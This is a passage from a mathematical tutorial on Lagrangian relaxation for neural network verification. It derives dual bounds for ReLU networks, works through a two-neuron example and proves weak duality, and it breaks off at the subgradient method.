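# Lagrangian relaxation for neural network verification: dual bounds that are valid at every step

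## The verification problem and the bounds it needs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property on every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because the set usually holds far more inputs than anyone could try, and a network that behaves well on a large sample can still fail on an untested input. Lagrangian relaxation, a long-established technique of mathematical optimisation, is one way to obtain a proof. It assigns a multiplier to each equation that defines the network, moves the weighted equations into the quantity to be maximised, and solves the much easier problem that remains. The result is an upper bound on how badly any input could violate the property. If the bound is zero or lower, no input violates it.

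Some properties do not suit this treatment. Nobody can write a formula that separates pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, and Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that with such a formula the network would probably be unnecessary. Robustness is easier to state precisely, since it means that small changes to an image should not change the label the network gives it. Most of the literature is about properties of that kind.

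### Networks and specifications

The notation here comes from *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018). A layered network turns an input vector $x^0$ into an output vector $x^L$ by repeating two steps:

$$z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \qquad x^{l+1} = h(z^l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1.$$

Training determines the weight matrix $W^l$ and the bias vector $b^l$. The vector $z^l$ contains the pre-activations of the neurons in layer $l$. The activation function $h$ maps each pre-activation separately to give the activations $x^{l+1}$, which are the input to the next layer. The most common choice of $h$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values unchanged (the neuron is then active) and replaces negative values with 0 (inactive). The sigmoid and tanh functions are smooth, S-shaped alternatives.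 A last layer with no activation function is the case $h(z) = z$.

Two more ingredients complete the problem: a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed inputs, and a linear inequality that the output should satisfy for all of them,

$$c \cdot x^L + d \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x^0 \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The left-hand side is the specification function. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and outputs ten scores, one per digit, with the highest score deciding the label. Given an image of an eight, let $\mathcal{S}$ contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small $\epsilon$. To prove that the network labels no image in $\mathcal{S}$ as "two", we set the entry of $c$ for "two" to $+1$, the entry for "eight" to $-1$, and all other entries and $d$ to 0. The specification function is then the score of "two" minus the score of "eight". If it stays at or below 0 throughout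 $\mathcal{S}$, the specification holds, with ties allowed. Nine such specifications, one for each wrong digit, establish that no wrong digit scores higher than "eight" on any image in $\mathcal{S}$.

### From a property to a maximisation

The largest value of the specification function over the allowed inputs is the maximum violation. The property holds exactly when this number is at most 0, so proving a statement about infinitely many inputs comes down to solving one maximisation problem:

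$$\begin{aligned} \max \quad & c \cdot x^L + d \\ \text{subject to} \quad & z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \quad l = 0, \dots, L-1, \\ & x^{l+1} = h(z^l), \quad l = 0, \dots, L-1, \\ & x^0 \in \mathcal{S}. \end{aligned}$$

This formulation treats every neuron's value as a variable, even though the input alone determines them all. The extra variables make each layer's computation a separate equation, which a relaxation can then loosen.

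The activation equations make the problem hard. A linear objective, like the one above, is easy to maximise over a convex set with a simple description, where convex means that the set contains the straight segment between any two of its points. The equations $z^l = W^l x^l + b^l$ alone would define such a set. For a ReLU, however, the pairs $(z, x) = (-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both satisfy $x = \max(0, z)$, but their midpoint $(0, \tfrac12)$ does not, so the permitted points do not form a convex set.

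In a ReLU network, one can get around this by splitting the problem into cases. If $\mathcal{S}$ is a box and we fix each neuron as active or inactive, each activation equation becomes linear, either $x = z$ with $z \ge 0$ or $x = 0$ with $z \le 0$. What remains is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, but $n$ neurons have $2^n$ activation patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that delays these case splits as long as it can, and ran it on 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Proving one property for 41 of the networks took 394,517 seconds in total, about four and a half days, and more than 1.5 million splits. The solver timed out on the other four.

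A cleverer way of splitting probably cannot remove the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard: a method that solved every instance in polynomial time would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found such a method. Katz and colleagues gave a proof for ReLU networks, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in it. The idea is to build logic out of neurons. In the problem 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or", and asks whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Let inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. Then $1 - p$ computes "not $p$", and $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$ computes "$p$ or $q$ or $r$". The sum of the clause values reaches the number of clauses only if all the clauses are true. To exclude fractional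 inputs, Sälzer and Lange add the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(p - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which equals 0 only at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and require it to be 0. A search for a suitable input to this network is then a search for a satisfying assignment.

Verification can stay hard even when the network is restricted. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with just one layer and one output, though they also found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) studies the form of the problem used here, whether a single output stays at or below a threshold on the whole input set, and shows that it is coNP-hard with one hidden layer. (NP problems ask whether a solution exists, and coNP problems ask whether none does.) According to *Fractal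 Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the problem is hard even with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. Approximation is hard too, since it is still NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum is 0 from one whose minimum exceeds a stated positive gap. Smooth activations don't remove the difficulty either. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that verifying a one-hidden-layer sigmoid network is an instance of sigmoidal programming, which is also NP-hard.

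Some of the networks people care about are hard to verify, which worst-case hardness alone does not imply. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a run of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year's contest, on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. After 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 remained open. For one classifier, 14.33% of the questions remained open, even though the designers had trained all six specifically to make robustness provable.

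### What an upper bound proves, and what an attack shows

Even without the exact maximum, we can bound it from below and above. Running the network on any allowed input gives a lower bound, because the value of the specification function there cannot exceed the maximum violation. Inputs with larger violations give tighter lower bounds, and attack algorithms search for such inputs. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that increases the violation and pulls it back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. The largest value found is an attack bound. If it is positive, the property is false, and the input that produced it is a counterexample that anyone can check.

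A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with an image of an eight and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Projected gradient descent with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no perturbation that changed the label, but exhaustive search found one that makes the network classify the image as a "two".

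An upper bound is a number that the maximum violation cannot exceed. If it is at most 0, the property holds for every allowed input. If it is positive, either the property is false, or it is true and the bound is too loose to prove it. An attack can settle the question only when the property is false, by finding a counterexample. If the upper bound is positive and the lower bound from an attack is at most 0, the question stays undecided.

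Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a method sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. A complete method also never ends with "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Methods that compute only an upper bound, including Lagrangian relaxation, are sound but incomplete. They can be used within complete methods, which divide a problem into cases and bound each case until every one is settled. The strongest tools in the 2026 competition work this way, with very fast bounds inside the search. The competition's scoring reflects how much soundness matters to the field, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even when a method is mathematically sound, a program that implements it can give wrong answers because of bugs or rounding errors. Ladner and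 colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample.

### Intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic

Lagrangian relaxation needs a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value before it can start. These intermediate bounds must hold for all allowed inputs. If one of them excludes a value that some allowed input produces, the final "upper bound" may lie below the true maximum, which makes the proof invalid. Intermediate bounds that are too loose keep the final bound valid but weaken it.

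Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to get them. Write $\underline{x}^l$ and $\overline{x}^l$ for the vectors of lower and upper limits on $x^l$, and likewise for $z^l$. Split the weight matrix into its positive entries $[W^l]_+$ and its negative entries $[W^l]_-$, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight carries a large input to a large output and a negative weight does the reverse, so

$$\begin{aligned} \underline{z}^l &= [W^l]_+\, \underline{x}^l + [W^l]_-\, \overline{x}^l + b^l, \\ \overline{z}^l &= [W^l]_+\, \overline{x}^l + [W^l]_-\, \underline{x}^l + b^l. \end{aligned}$$

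ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease as their input grows, which makes the activation step simpler still:

$$\underline{x}^{l+1} = h(\underline{z}^l), \qquad \overline{x}^{l+1} = h(\overline{z}^l).$$

One pass through the network applies these formulas layer by layer, starting from the range of each input coordinate. Gowal and colleagues save some work by tracking the midpoint $m$ and the radius $r$ of each interval. A linear layer sends $m$ to $Wm + b$ and $r$ to $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The whole computation then takes about as much work as running the network twice.

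The limits alone can fix a ReLU's behavior. If $\underline{z} \ge 0$, the neuron is active on every allowed input and its equation is $x = z$. If $\overline{z} \le 0$, its output is always 0. Only neurons whose interval straddles zero contribute to the nonconvexity. Katz and colleagues found that after the solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter limits often fixed all the rest.

Carrying the intervals through to the output also gives an upper bound on the maximum violation, $[c]_+ \cdot \overline{x}^L + [c]_- \cdot \underline{x}^L + d$. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still ranks interval arithmetic as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods. Gowal and colleagues showed that putting the interval bound into the training objective can produce networks whose interval bounds are tight. But for a verification-agnostic network,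 one trained without regard to whether it will be easy to verify, the intervals are often far too wide.

### A running example

A network with two neurons is enough to show what goes wrong. It has one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Both neurons receive $x$ unchanged, so $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x$, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

In the general notation, $L = 1$, both weights are 1, the biases are 0, $c = (1, -1)$ and $d = 0$. The property to prove is $y \le 0$. It is true because the two terms are equal for every $x$, so the output is always 0. The maximum violation is therefore 0, and every attack returns 0.

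Interval arithmetic puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ each in $[-1, 1]$, and therefore both ReLU outputs in $[0, 1]$. The upper bound on their difference is then 1, so the property remains unproved. Reaching that bound would require $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 \le 0$, but no single $x$ satisfies both conditions. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the calculation doesn't account for the two neurons sharing an input.

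This kind of loss grows with depth, as the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes. If $y$ feeds into another pair of neurons built in the same way but with input weights of 2, the true output is still 0 but the interval bound doubles. Adding $k$ such pairs gives a bound of $2^k$.

Gowal and colleagues recover part of the loss by merging $c$ with the last linear layer before computing bounds, so that terms common to two scores cancel. That does not help here, because the two copies of $x$ pass through separate ReLUs before they are combined. A better bound has to keep some link between $z_1$ and $z_2$, which Lagrange multipliers can supply.

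Dvijotham and colleagues, then at DeepMind, presented the method at the 2018 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The exact solvers of the time struggled with large networks and relied on piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The new method accepted any activation function, and a user could stop it at any point and still have a valid bound.

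## Relaxing the layer equations: how the dual function is built

In the two-neuron example, interval arithmetic gave a bound of 1 because it let $z_1$ and $z_2$ take different values, although both equal $x$. Lagrangian relaxation also lets them differ, but for every equation in the network it adds to the objective a multiplier times the difference between the equation's two sides. Well-chosen multipliers reduce how much the objective can gain from combinations of values that no input could produce, which lowers the bound.

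### The Lagrangian

Start from the maximisation problem and move everything in each equation to one side, which gives $z^l - W^l x^l - b^l = 0$ for the linear layers and $x^{l+1} - h(z^l) = 0$ for the activations. Attach a vector $\mu^l$ to the first and a vector $\lambda^l$ to the second, each with one entry per neuron, and add the products to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = c \cdot x^L + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \mu^l \cdot \left(z^l - W^l x^l - b^l\right) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lambda^l \cdot \left(x^{l+1} - h(z^l)\right).$$

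This is the Lagrangian. Now drop the equations themselves. The only constraints left are the input set and the intermediate bounds, and the largest value of $\mathcal{L}$ under them is the dual function:

$$g(\lambda, \mu) = \max_{x, z}\ \mathcal{L} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^0 \in \mathcal{S}, \quad \underline{z}^l \le z^l \le \overline{z}^l, \quad \underline{x}^l \le x^l \le \overline{x}^l.$$

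The multipliers stay fixed during this maximisation. Values of $x$ and $z$ that come from a real input satisfy every equation, so the added terms are zero for them and $g$ is at least the maximum violation. The second stage minimises $g$ over the multipliers to tighten the bound.

The multipliers may be positive or negative because each one belongs to an equation, and the two sides of an equation can differ in either direction. A multiplier for an inequality must have a fixed sign. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses both kinds in one Lagrangian, with non-negative multipliers for the inequalities that limit the input and multipliers of either sign for the equations of the linear layers.

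One of the $\lambda$ vectors is not really a choice. The output $x^L$ appears in only two places, and together they contribute $(c + \lambda^{L-1}) \cdot x^L$. Setting $\lambda^{L-1} = -c$ cancels this term, and what remains of the output's activation equation is $c \cdot h(z^{L-1})$. Dvijotham and colleagues get the same result by substituting $h(z^{L-1})$ for $x^L$ before they relax anything. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, instead keep $x^L$ as a variable with its own bounds and leave its multiplier free. The extra freedom cannot improve the bound. For a single output neuron with any $\lambda$,

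$$\max_{x}\,(c + \lambda)\,x + \max_{z}\,\big[\mu z - \lambda h(z)\big] \ \ge\ \max_{z}\,\big[\mu z + c\,h(z)\big],$$

because the $x$ on the left can always take the value $h(z)$, as long as the bounds on $x$ allow it, which interval bounds do. The right-hand side is what $\lambda = -c$ gives. From here on, $\lambda^{L-1}$ therefore stands for $-c$, and only $\lambda^0, \dots, \lambda^{L-2}$ are free.

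### Splitting the maximisation by layer

The original problem was hard because its equations tied all the layers together. In the Lagrangian, each term contains the variables of one layer only. To see this, collect everything that multiplies a hidden activation vector $x^l$. One contribution comes from the activation equation that produces $x^l$, and the other from the linear layer that reads it:

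$$\lambda^{l-1} \cdot x^l - \mu^l \cdot W^l x^l = \left(\lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l\right) \cdot x^l,$$

where $(W^l)^\top$ is the transpose of the weight matrix. Each $z^l$ likewise appears only in $\mu^l \cdot z^l - \lambda^l \cdot h(z^l)$. The constraints don't link the layers either, so the maximum of the whole sum is the sum of separate maxima.

For each hidden activation vector, $l = 1, \dots, L-1$, the problem is to maximise a linear function over a box. Write $a^l = \lambda^{l-1} - (W^l)^\top \mu^l$ for its coefficients. Each coordinate of $x^l$ goes to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative, which gives

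$$f_l(\lambda^{l-1}, \mu^l) = [a^l]_+ \cdot \overline{x}^l + [a^l]_- \cdot \underline{x}^l - b^l \cdot \mu^l.$$

The activation function works on each neuron separately, so the problem for $z^l$ breaks up further, into one problem per neuron $k$ with a single unknown:

$$\tilde f_{l,k}(\lambda^l_k, \mu^l_k) = \max_{\underline{z}^l_k \le z \le \overline{z}^l_k} \ \mu^l_k\, z - \lambda^l_k\, h(z).$$

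These problems now contain all of the network's nonconvexity. Each requires finding the highest point of a curve over an interval, and for the usual activation functions a short formula gives that point.

The input is left over. No activation equation produces $x^0$, so only $\mu^0$ acts on it:

$$f_0(\mu^0) = \max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}} \ -\left((W^0)^\top \mu^0\right) \cdot x^0 - b^0 \cdot \mu^0.$$

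If $\mathcal{S}$ is a box, the solution has the same form as $f_l$. Other input sets work as long as we can efficiently maximise a linear function over them.

Adding the pieces gives the whole dual function:

$$g(\lambda, \mu) = d + f_0(\mu^0) + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} f_l(\lambda^{l-1}, \mu^l) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \sum_k \tilde f_{l,k}(\lambda^l_k, \mu^l_k), \qquad \lambda^{L-1} = -c.$$

If every free multiplier is 0, the dual function reduces to the interval bound on the specification function. The terms $f_0$ and $f_l$ are 0, the hidden neurons contribute 0, and each output neuron contributes the largest value of $c_k h(z)$ on its interval. An optimisation that starts from zero multipliers and keeps its best value therefore never gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* uses the same reduction for a baseline that always outputs zero multipliers.

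The separate names $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are only a convenience. One can also treat linear and activation layers as instances of a general layer $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$ with one multiplier vector each, as that paper does. The method then requires, for each layer, an efficient way to maximise $\mu \cdot x - \lambda \cdot h_k(x)$ over a box. Convolutions and average pooling meet this requirement because they are linear maps. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) derives the same dual from a more general construction in which a multiplier can be any function of a layer's value, and ordinary multipliers are the linear case.

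### ReLU neurons

For a ReLU, the function $\mu z - \lambda \max(0, z)$ has slope $\mu$ to the left of 0 and slope $\mu - \lambda$ to the right. A function made of two straight pieces reaches its maximum at an end of one of them. If the interval straddles 0, there are only three candidates, the two limits and 0 itself:

$$\tilde f(\lambda, \mu) = \max\big(\mu\,\underline{z},\ \ 0,\ \ (\mu - \lambda)\,\overline{z}\big) \qquad \text{if } \underline{z} < 0 < \overline{z}.$$

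When the intermediate bounds already fix the neuron as active or inactive, only one straight piece is left, so it is enough to check the two limits:

$$\tilde f(\lambda, \mu) = \begin{cases} \max\big((\mu - \lambda)\,\underline{z},\ (\mu - \lambda)\,\overline{z}\big) & \text{if } \underline{z} \ge 0 \text{ (always active)}, \\ \max\big(\mu\,\underline{z},\ \mu\,\overline{z}\big) & \text{if } \overline{z} \le 0 \text{ (always inactive)}. \end{cases}$$

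In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) call the two fixed types "passing" and "blocking", and they call a neuron "ambiguous" if its interval straddles 0.

### The dual of the running example

The two-neuron network has $L = 1$, so it has no hidden activation vectors between layers and no free $\lambda$. The last $\lambda$ is $-c = (-1, 1)$. Two multipliers remain, $\mu_1$ for the equation $z_1 - x = 0$ and $\mu_2$ for $z_2 - x = 0$.

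Both intervals are $[-1, 1]$, so both neurons need the three-candidate formula. The first contributes the maximum of $\mu_1 z + \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which is $\max(-\mu_1, 0, 1 + \mu_1)$. The second contributes the maximum of $\mu_2 z - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which is $\max(-\mu_2, 0, \mu_2 - 1)$. The input contributes the maximum of $-(\mu_1 + \mu_2)\,x$ over $[-1, 1]$, which is $|\mu_1 + \mu_2|$. Altogether

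$$g(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \max(-\mu_1,\, 0,\, 1 + \mu_1) + \max(-\mu_2,\, 0,\, \mu_2 - 1) + |\mu_1 + \mu_2|.$$

At $(0, 0)$ this is $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$, the interval bound, and at $(-0.5, 0.5)$ it is $0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5$.

No other choice gives a lower value of $g$. The first term is at least as large as both $-\mu_1$ and $1 + \mu_1$, so it is at least their average, which is $0.5$ for every $\mu_1$. The other two terms are never negative, so the minimum of $g$ is $0.5$. The true maximum violation is 0, so the relaxation gap is $0.5$.

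With $\mu_1 = 0$, the first neuron contributes most at $z_1 = 1$, where its contribution is 1. Lowering $\mu_1$ to $-0.5$ reduces that contribution by $0.5$ and raises the contribution at $z_1 = -1$ by $0.5$, so both are now $0.5$. Lowering $\mu_1$ further would raise the contribution at $z_1 = -1$ above $0.5$. Setting $\mu_2 = 0.5$ cancels the effect of $\mu_1$ on the input, and the second neuron still contributes nothing.

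The dual therefore fails to prove $y \le 0$ for this network. It does prove some weaker properties that interval bounds cannot, such as $y \le 0.6$. For that property, $d = -0.6$, the interval bound is $0.4$, and the dual bound is $-0.1$.

### Why the intermediate bounds matter

The intermediate bounds are redundant in the original problem because the layer equations already force each neuron to take a value that some allowed input produces, and all such values lie within the bounds. Relaxing the equations leaves the bounds as the only limits on the values of $x^l$ and $z^l$.

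In the running example, if $z_1$ has no bounds, its term becomes the maximum of $\mu_1 z + \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ over all real $z$. As $z$ grows, this expression goes to infinity unless $\mu_1 \le -1$, and as $z$ falls, it goes to infinity unless $\mu_1 \ge 0$. No multiplier satisfies both conditions, so $g$ is infinite everywhere and the method gives no finite bound. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) points out the same problem in general: without intermediate bounds, only the input's own term contains any information about the input set.

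Bounds that are valid but too wide do less harm than invalid ones, but they can still loosen the final bound considerably. Suppose both pre-activations in the example are given the interval $[-r, r]$ for some $r > 1$. The first neuron's term becomes $\max(-r\mu_1,\, 0,\, r(1 + \mu_1))$, which is at least $r/2$ by the same averaging argument. The multipliers $(-0.5, 0.5)$ reach that value, so the best dual bound is $r/2$. Doubling the width of the intervals therefore doubles the final bound, and no choice of multipliers can reduce it.

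Tighter bounds also help, as splitting the example's input interval at 0 shows. For $x \in [0, 1]$, both neurons are active, and $\mu = (-1, 1)$ makes all three terms 0. For $x \in [-1, 0]$, both are inactive, and $\mu = (0, 0)$ makes all three terms 0. Together, these results prove $y \le 0$, which was not possible without the split. Complete verifiers use this effect when they split a problem into cases, a scheme known as branch and bound.

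One way to tighten the bounds without splitting is to run the dual method on the hidden neurons. Dvijotham and colleagues replace the specification function with a single neuron's value, compute a dual bound on it, and use the result as a new intermediate bound for the final problem. This means solving two problems for each neuron, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that a practical network may require millions of them. According to De Palma and colleagues, verifiers therefore usually compute intermediate bounds by fast propagation and use the slower relaxation only for the output.

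Intermediate bounds can be any set that contains every value an allowed input can produce, not only a box. Jordan and colleagues use zonotopes, the shapes made by applying a linear map to a cube and shifting the result. Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent two neurons moving together. In the running example, the segment of points with $z_1 = z_2$ is a zonotope, and maximising over it instead of the square gives a bound of exactly 0, even with zero multipliers. But the problem for a layer no longer splits into separate neurons. Jordan and colleagues prove that solving it over a zonotope is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard, so they have to relax it again, for instance by treating the neurons in pairs. Boxes are weaker, but with them each piece of the dual can still be solved by a formula.

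### Convexity

The dual function $g$ is convex, so a search for its minimum cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. For fixed $x$ and $z$, the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, apart from a constant, because each multiplier appears once, times a fixed number. This holds even if the activation function $h$ is nonlinear, since $h(z)$ is a fixed number once $z$ has a value. The dual function is the maximum of these linear functions over all permitted choices of $x$ and $z$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

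The function $g$ is convex because it is the maximum of a family of linear functions. Halfway between two settings of the multipliers, each linear function equals the average of its values at the two settings, which is at most the average of $g$ at those settings. The maximum of the linear functions, $g$ itself, is therefore also at most that average. In the running example, three candidates for each neuron and two ends of the input interval give 18 linear functions of $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$. The graph of $g$ is the upper surface of the corresponding 18 planes, with a single lowest point at $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

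Since the multipliers are also unrestricted, the second stage of the method is an unconstrained convex minimisation. Dvijotham and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dual by Kolter and Wong, in which the multipliers had to satisfy constraints. Kolter and Wong rewrote their problem to remove the constraints, which made it non-convex.

### The slope of the dual function

To lower $g$, one needs to know how it changes with the multipliers. But $g$ has a kink and no unique slope where several of the linear functions tie for the largest. One can instead use a subgradient, which is the slope of any linear function that equals $g$ at the current point and never exceeds $g$ anywhere.

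Evaluating $g$ produces a subgradient almost for free. Let $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{z}$ be values that attain the maximum for the current multipliers. The Lagrangian with these values held fixed is one of the linear functions, it equals $g$ at the current point, and it lies nowhere above $g$. Its slopes are the amounts by which the equations fail:

$$\hat{z}^l - W^l \hat{x}^l - b^l \ \text{ for } \mu^l, \qquad \hat{x}^{l+1} - h(\hat{z}^l) \ \text{ for } \lambda^l.$$

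If all of them are 0, then $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{z}$ are the values the network computes on the allowed input $\hat{x}^0$. The bound is then exact, because the specification function attains it there.

In the running example at $(0, 0)$, the first neuron's best value is $\hat{z}_1 = 1$. All values in $[-1, 0]$ are equally good for the second neuron, as are all values in $[-1, 1]$ for the input. If we choose $\hat{z}_2 = -1$ and $\hat{x} = 0$, the two equations fail by $1 - 0 = 1$ and $-1 - 0 = -1$, so $(1, -1)$ is a subgradient. Moving in the opposite direction with step size $0.5$ leads to $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which happens to be the minimum. If we had chosen $\hat{z}_2 = 0$ instead, the same step size would have led to $(-0.5, 0)$, where $g$ is still 1.

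At the minimum of $g$, the first neuron has two best values, $-1$ and $1$, and the second has only $0$. Neither pair can come from a real input, since $z_1$ and $z_2$ should be equal, but the average of $-1$ and $1$ equals the second neuron's value. This is why $g$ cannot go any lower. Moving $\mu_1$ in one direction raises the value attained at $z_1 = 1$, and moving it in the other raises the value attained at $z_1 = -1$.

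### What one evaluation costs

Let $N$ be the number of neurons in the network, counting the outputs but not the inputs. The $\mu$ vectors have $N$ entries in total, and each hidden neuron adds one free $\lambda$, so there are fewer than $2N$ multipliers. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 10 outputs has 210 neurons and 410 multipliers. Its weight matrices have 89,400 entries.

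Almost all the computation is multiplication by the weight matrices. Evaluating $g$ requires $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$ for every layer, the same kind of product that backpropagation computes. The small problems with explicit solutions then take a few operations per neuron. The subgradient also requires $W^l \hat{x}^l + b^l$ for every layer, the same kind of computation as in an ordinary run of the network. Evaluating $g$ and its subgradient therefore takes about as much computation as one backward and one forward pass.

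The layers can be processed in parallel, rather than one after another as in an ordinary pass, because $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$ depends only on that layer's own multipliers. De Palma and colleagues add that the method can reuse software written for training. For a convolutional layer, a program can call the standard convolution routine without building the large, repetitive matrix $W^l$. Separate bounding problems can also run in parallel, like the images in a training batch, and in their branch-and-bound experiments up to 45,000 bounding computations ran at once.

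### Dropping the activation multipliers

About half of the multipliers are unnecessary. The argument that fixed the last $\lambda$ at $-c$ also works for the earlier ones. Each $\lambda^{l-1}$ occurs only in $f_l$ and in the problems for the neurons that produce $x^l$. Replacing it by $(W^l)^\top \mu^l$ makes the coefficients $a^l$ vanish and never raises the bound, again because $x^l$ could have taken the value $h(z^{l-1})$. De Palma and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks and any $\mu$ and $\lambda$. The $\mu$ vectors are then the only free variables, and the smallest value of $g$ does not change.

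Salman and colleagues derive the same relation differently. They place intermediate bounds on the pre-activations only. A linear function of an unbounded $x^l$ has a finite maximum only if its coefficients are all 0, so they can get a bound only if $\lambda^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top \mu^l$. Dvijotham and colleagues bound $x^l$, which keeps $g$ finite for every choice of multipliers.

The running example shows the reduction if we write its subtraction as a second linear layer, with weights $(1, -1)$ and no activation function. There are now five free multipliers: $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ as before, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for the two ReLU equations, and $\nu$ for the equation that defines $y$. Interval arithmetic puts both ReLU outputs in $[0, 1]$ and $y$ in $[-1, 1]$, so the dual function is

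$$\begin{aligned} g = {} & \max(-\mu_1,\, 0,\, \mu_1 - \lambda_1) + \max(-\mu_2,\, 0,\, \mu_2 - \lambda_2) + |\mu_1 + \mu_2| \\ & + \max(0,\, \lambda_1 - \nu) + \max(0,\, \lambda_2 + \nu) + |1 + \nu|. \end{aligned}$$

Setting $\nu = -1$ removes the last term, and $\lambda = (-1, 1)$ then removes the two before it. This leaves the earlier function of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with the same minimum of $0.5$.

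## Why every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound

For the two-neuron network, the multipliers $(0, 0)$ gave an upper bound of 1, and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ gave $0.5$. A poor choice such as $(100, -7)$ gives $101 + 7 + 93 = 201$. That bound is useless but still correct, because the output never exceeds 0. For any choice of multipliers, the dual function is at least as large as the maximum violation. This fact is called weak duality, and it lets us stop the search for multipliers at any point and still have a valid upper bound.

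### The proof

Choose any allowed input $x^0$, run the network on it, and let $x$ and $z$ stand for the values that this run produces.

1. These values are candidates in the maximisation that defines $g$. The input belongs to $\mathcal{S}$, and every neuron's value lies within its intermediate bounds, because those bounds hold for all allowed inputs.
2. The values satisfy every layer equation, so each multiplier multiplies a zero. The Lagrangian then equals $c \cdot x^L + d$, whatever the multipliers are.
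3. The dual function is the largest value of the Lagrangian over all candidates, so it is at least as large as the value for this one.

In symbols,

$$c \cdot x^L + d \;=\; \mathcal{L}(x, z; \lambda, \mu) \;\le\; \max_{x', z'} \mathcal{L}(x', z'; \lambda, \mu) \;=\; g(\lambda, \mu).$$

Since $x^0$ was arbitrary, the inequality also holds for the worst allowed input, where the left-hand side is the maximum violation.

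The proof does not require convexity or a particular activation function, and it does not depend on how the multipliers were chosen. Someone could guess them, copy them from a similar problem, or predict them with a second neural network. Even a bug in the search cannot make the bound invalid, as long as the program evaluates $g$ correctly at the end.

Lagrangian relaxation is much older than neural network verification. *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems* counts it among the most useful computational ideas of the 1970s. The paper describes many hard integer problems as easy problems with a few complicating constraints, and notes that moving those constraints into the objective leaves an easy problem whose optimal value bounds that of the original.

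We can also see where a bound is loose. The dual function $g$ is a sum of separate maxima, and running the network on an input gives one candidate value for each maximum. The difference between $g$ and the network's output is therefore the sum of the gaps between each maximum and its candidate. In the running example with $x = 0.4$ and multipliers $(-0.5, 0.5)$, the first neuron's term has a maximum of $0.5$, but its value at this input is $-0.5 \cdot 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.2$. The second neuron's term has a maximum of $0$, and its value is $0.5 \cdot 0.4 - 0.4 = -0.2$. The input term's maximum and its value at this input are both $0$. The gaps of $0.3$ and $0.2$ add up to $0.5$, which is the difference between the bound and the true output.

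### The subgradient method

Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, but we want a small one. The subgradient method starts anywhere and repeatedly moves the multipliers against the subgradient, whose entries are the amounts by which the maximisers $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{z}$ violate the layer equations. Step $t$ with step size $\alpha_t > 0$ is

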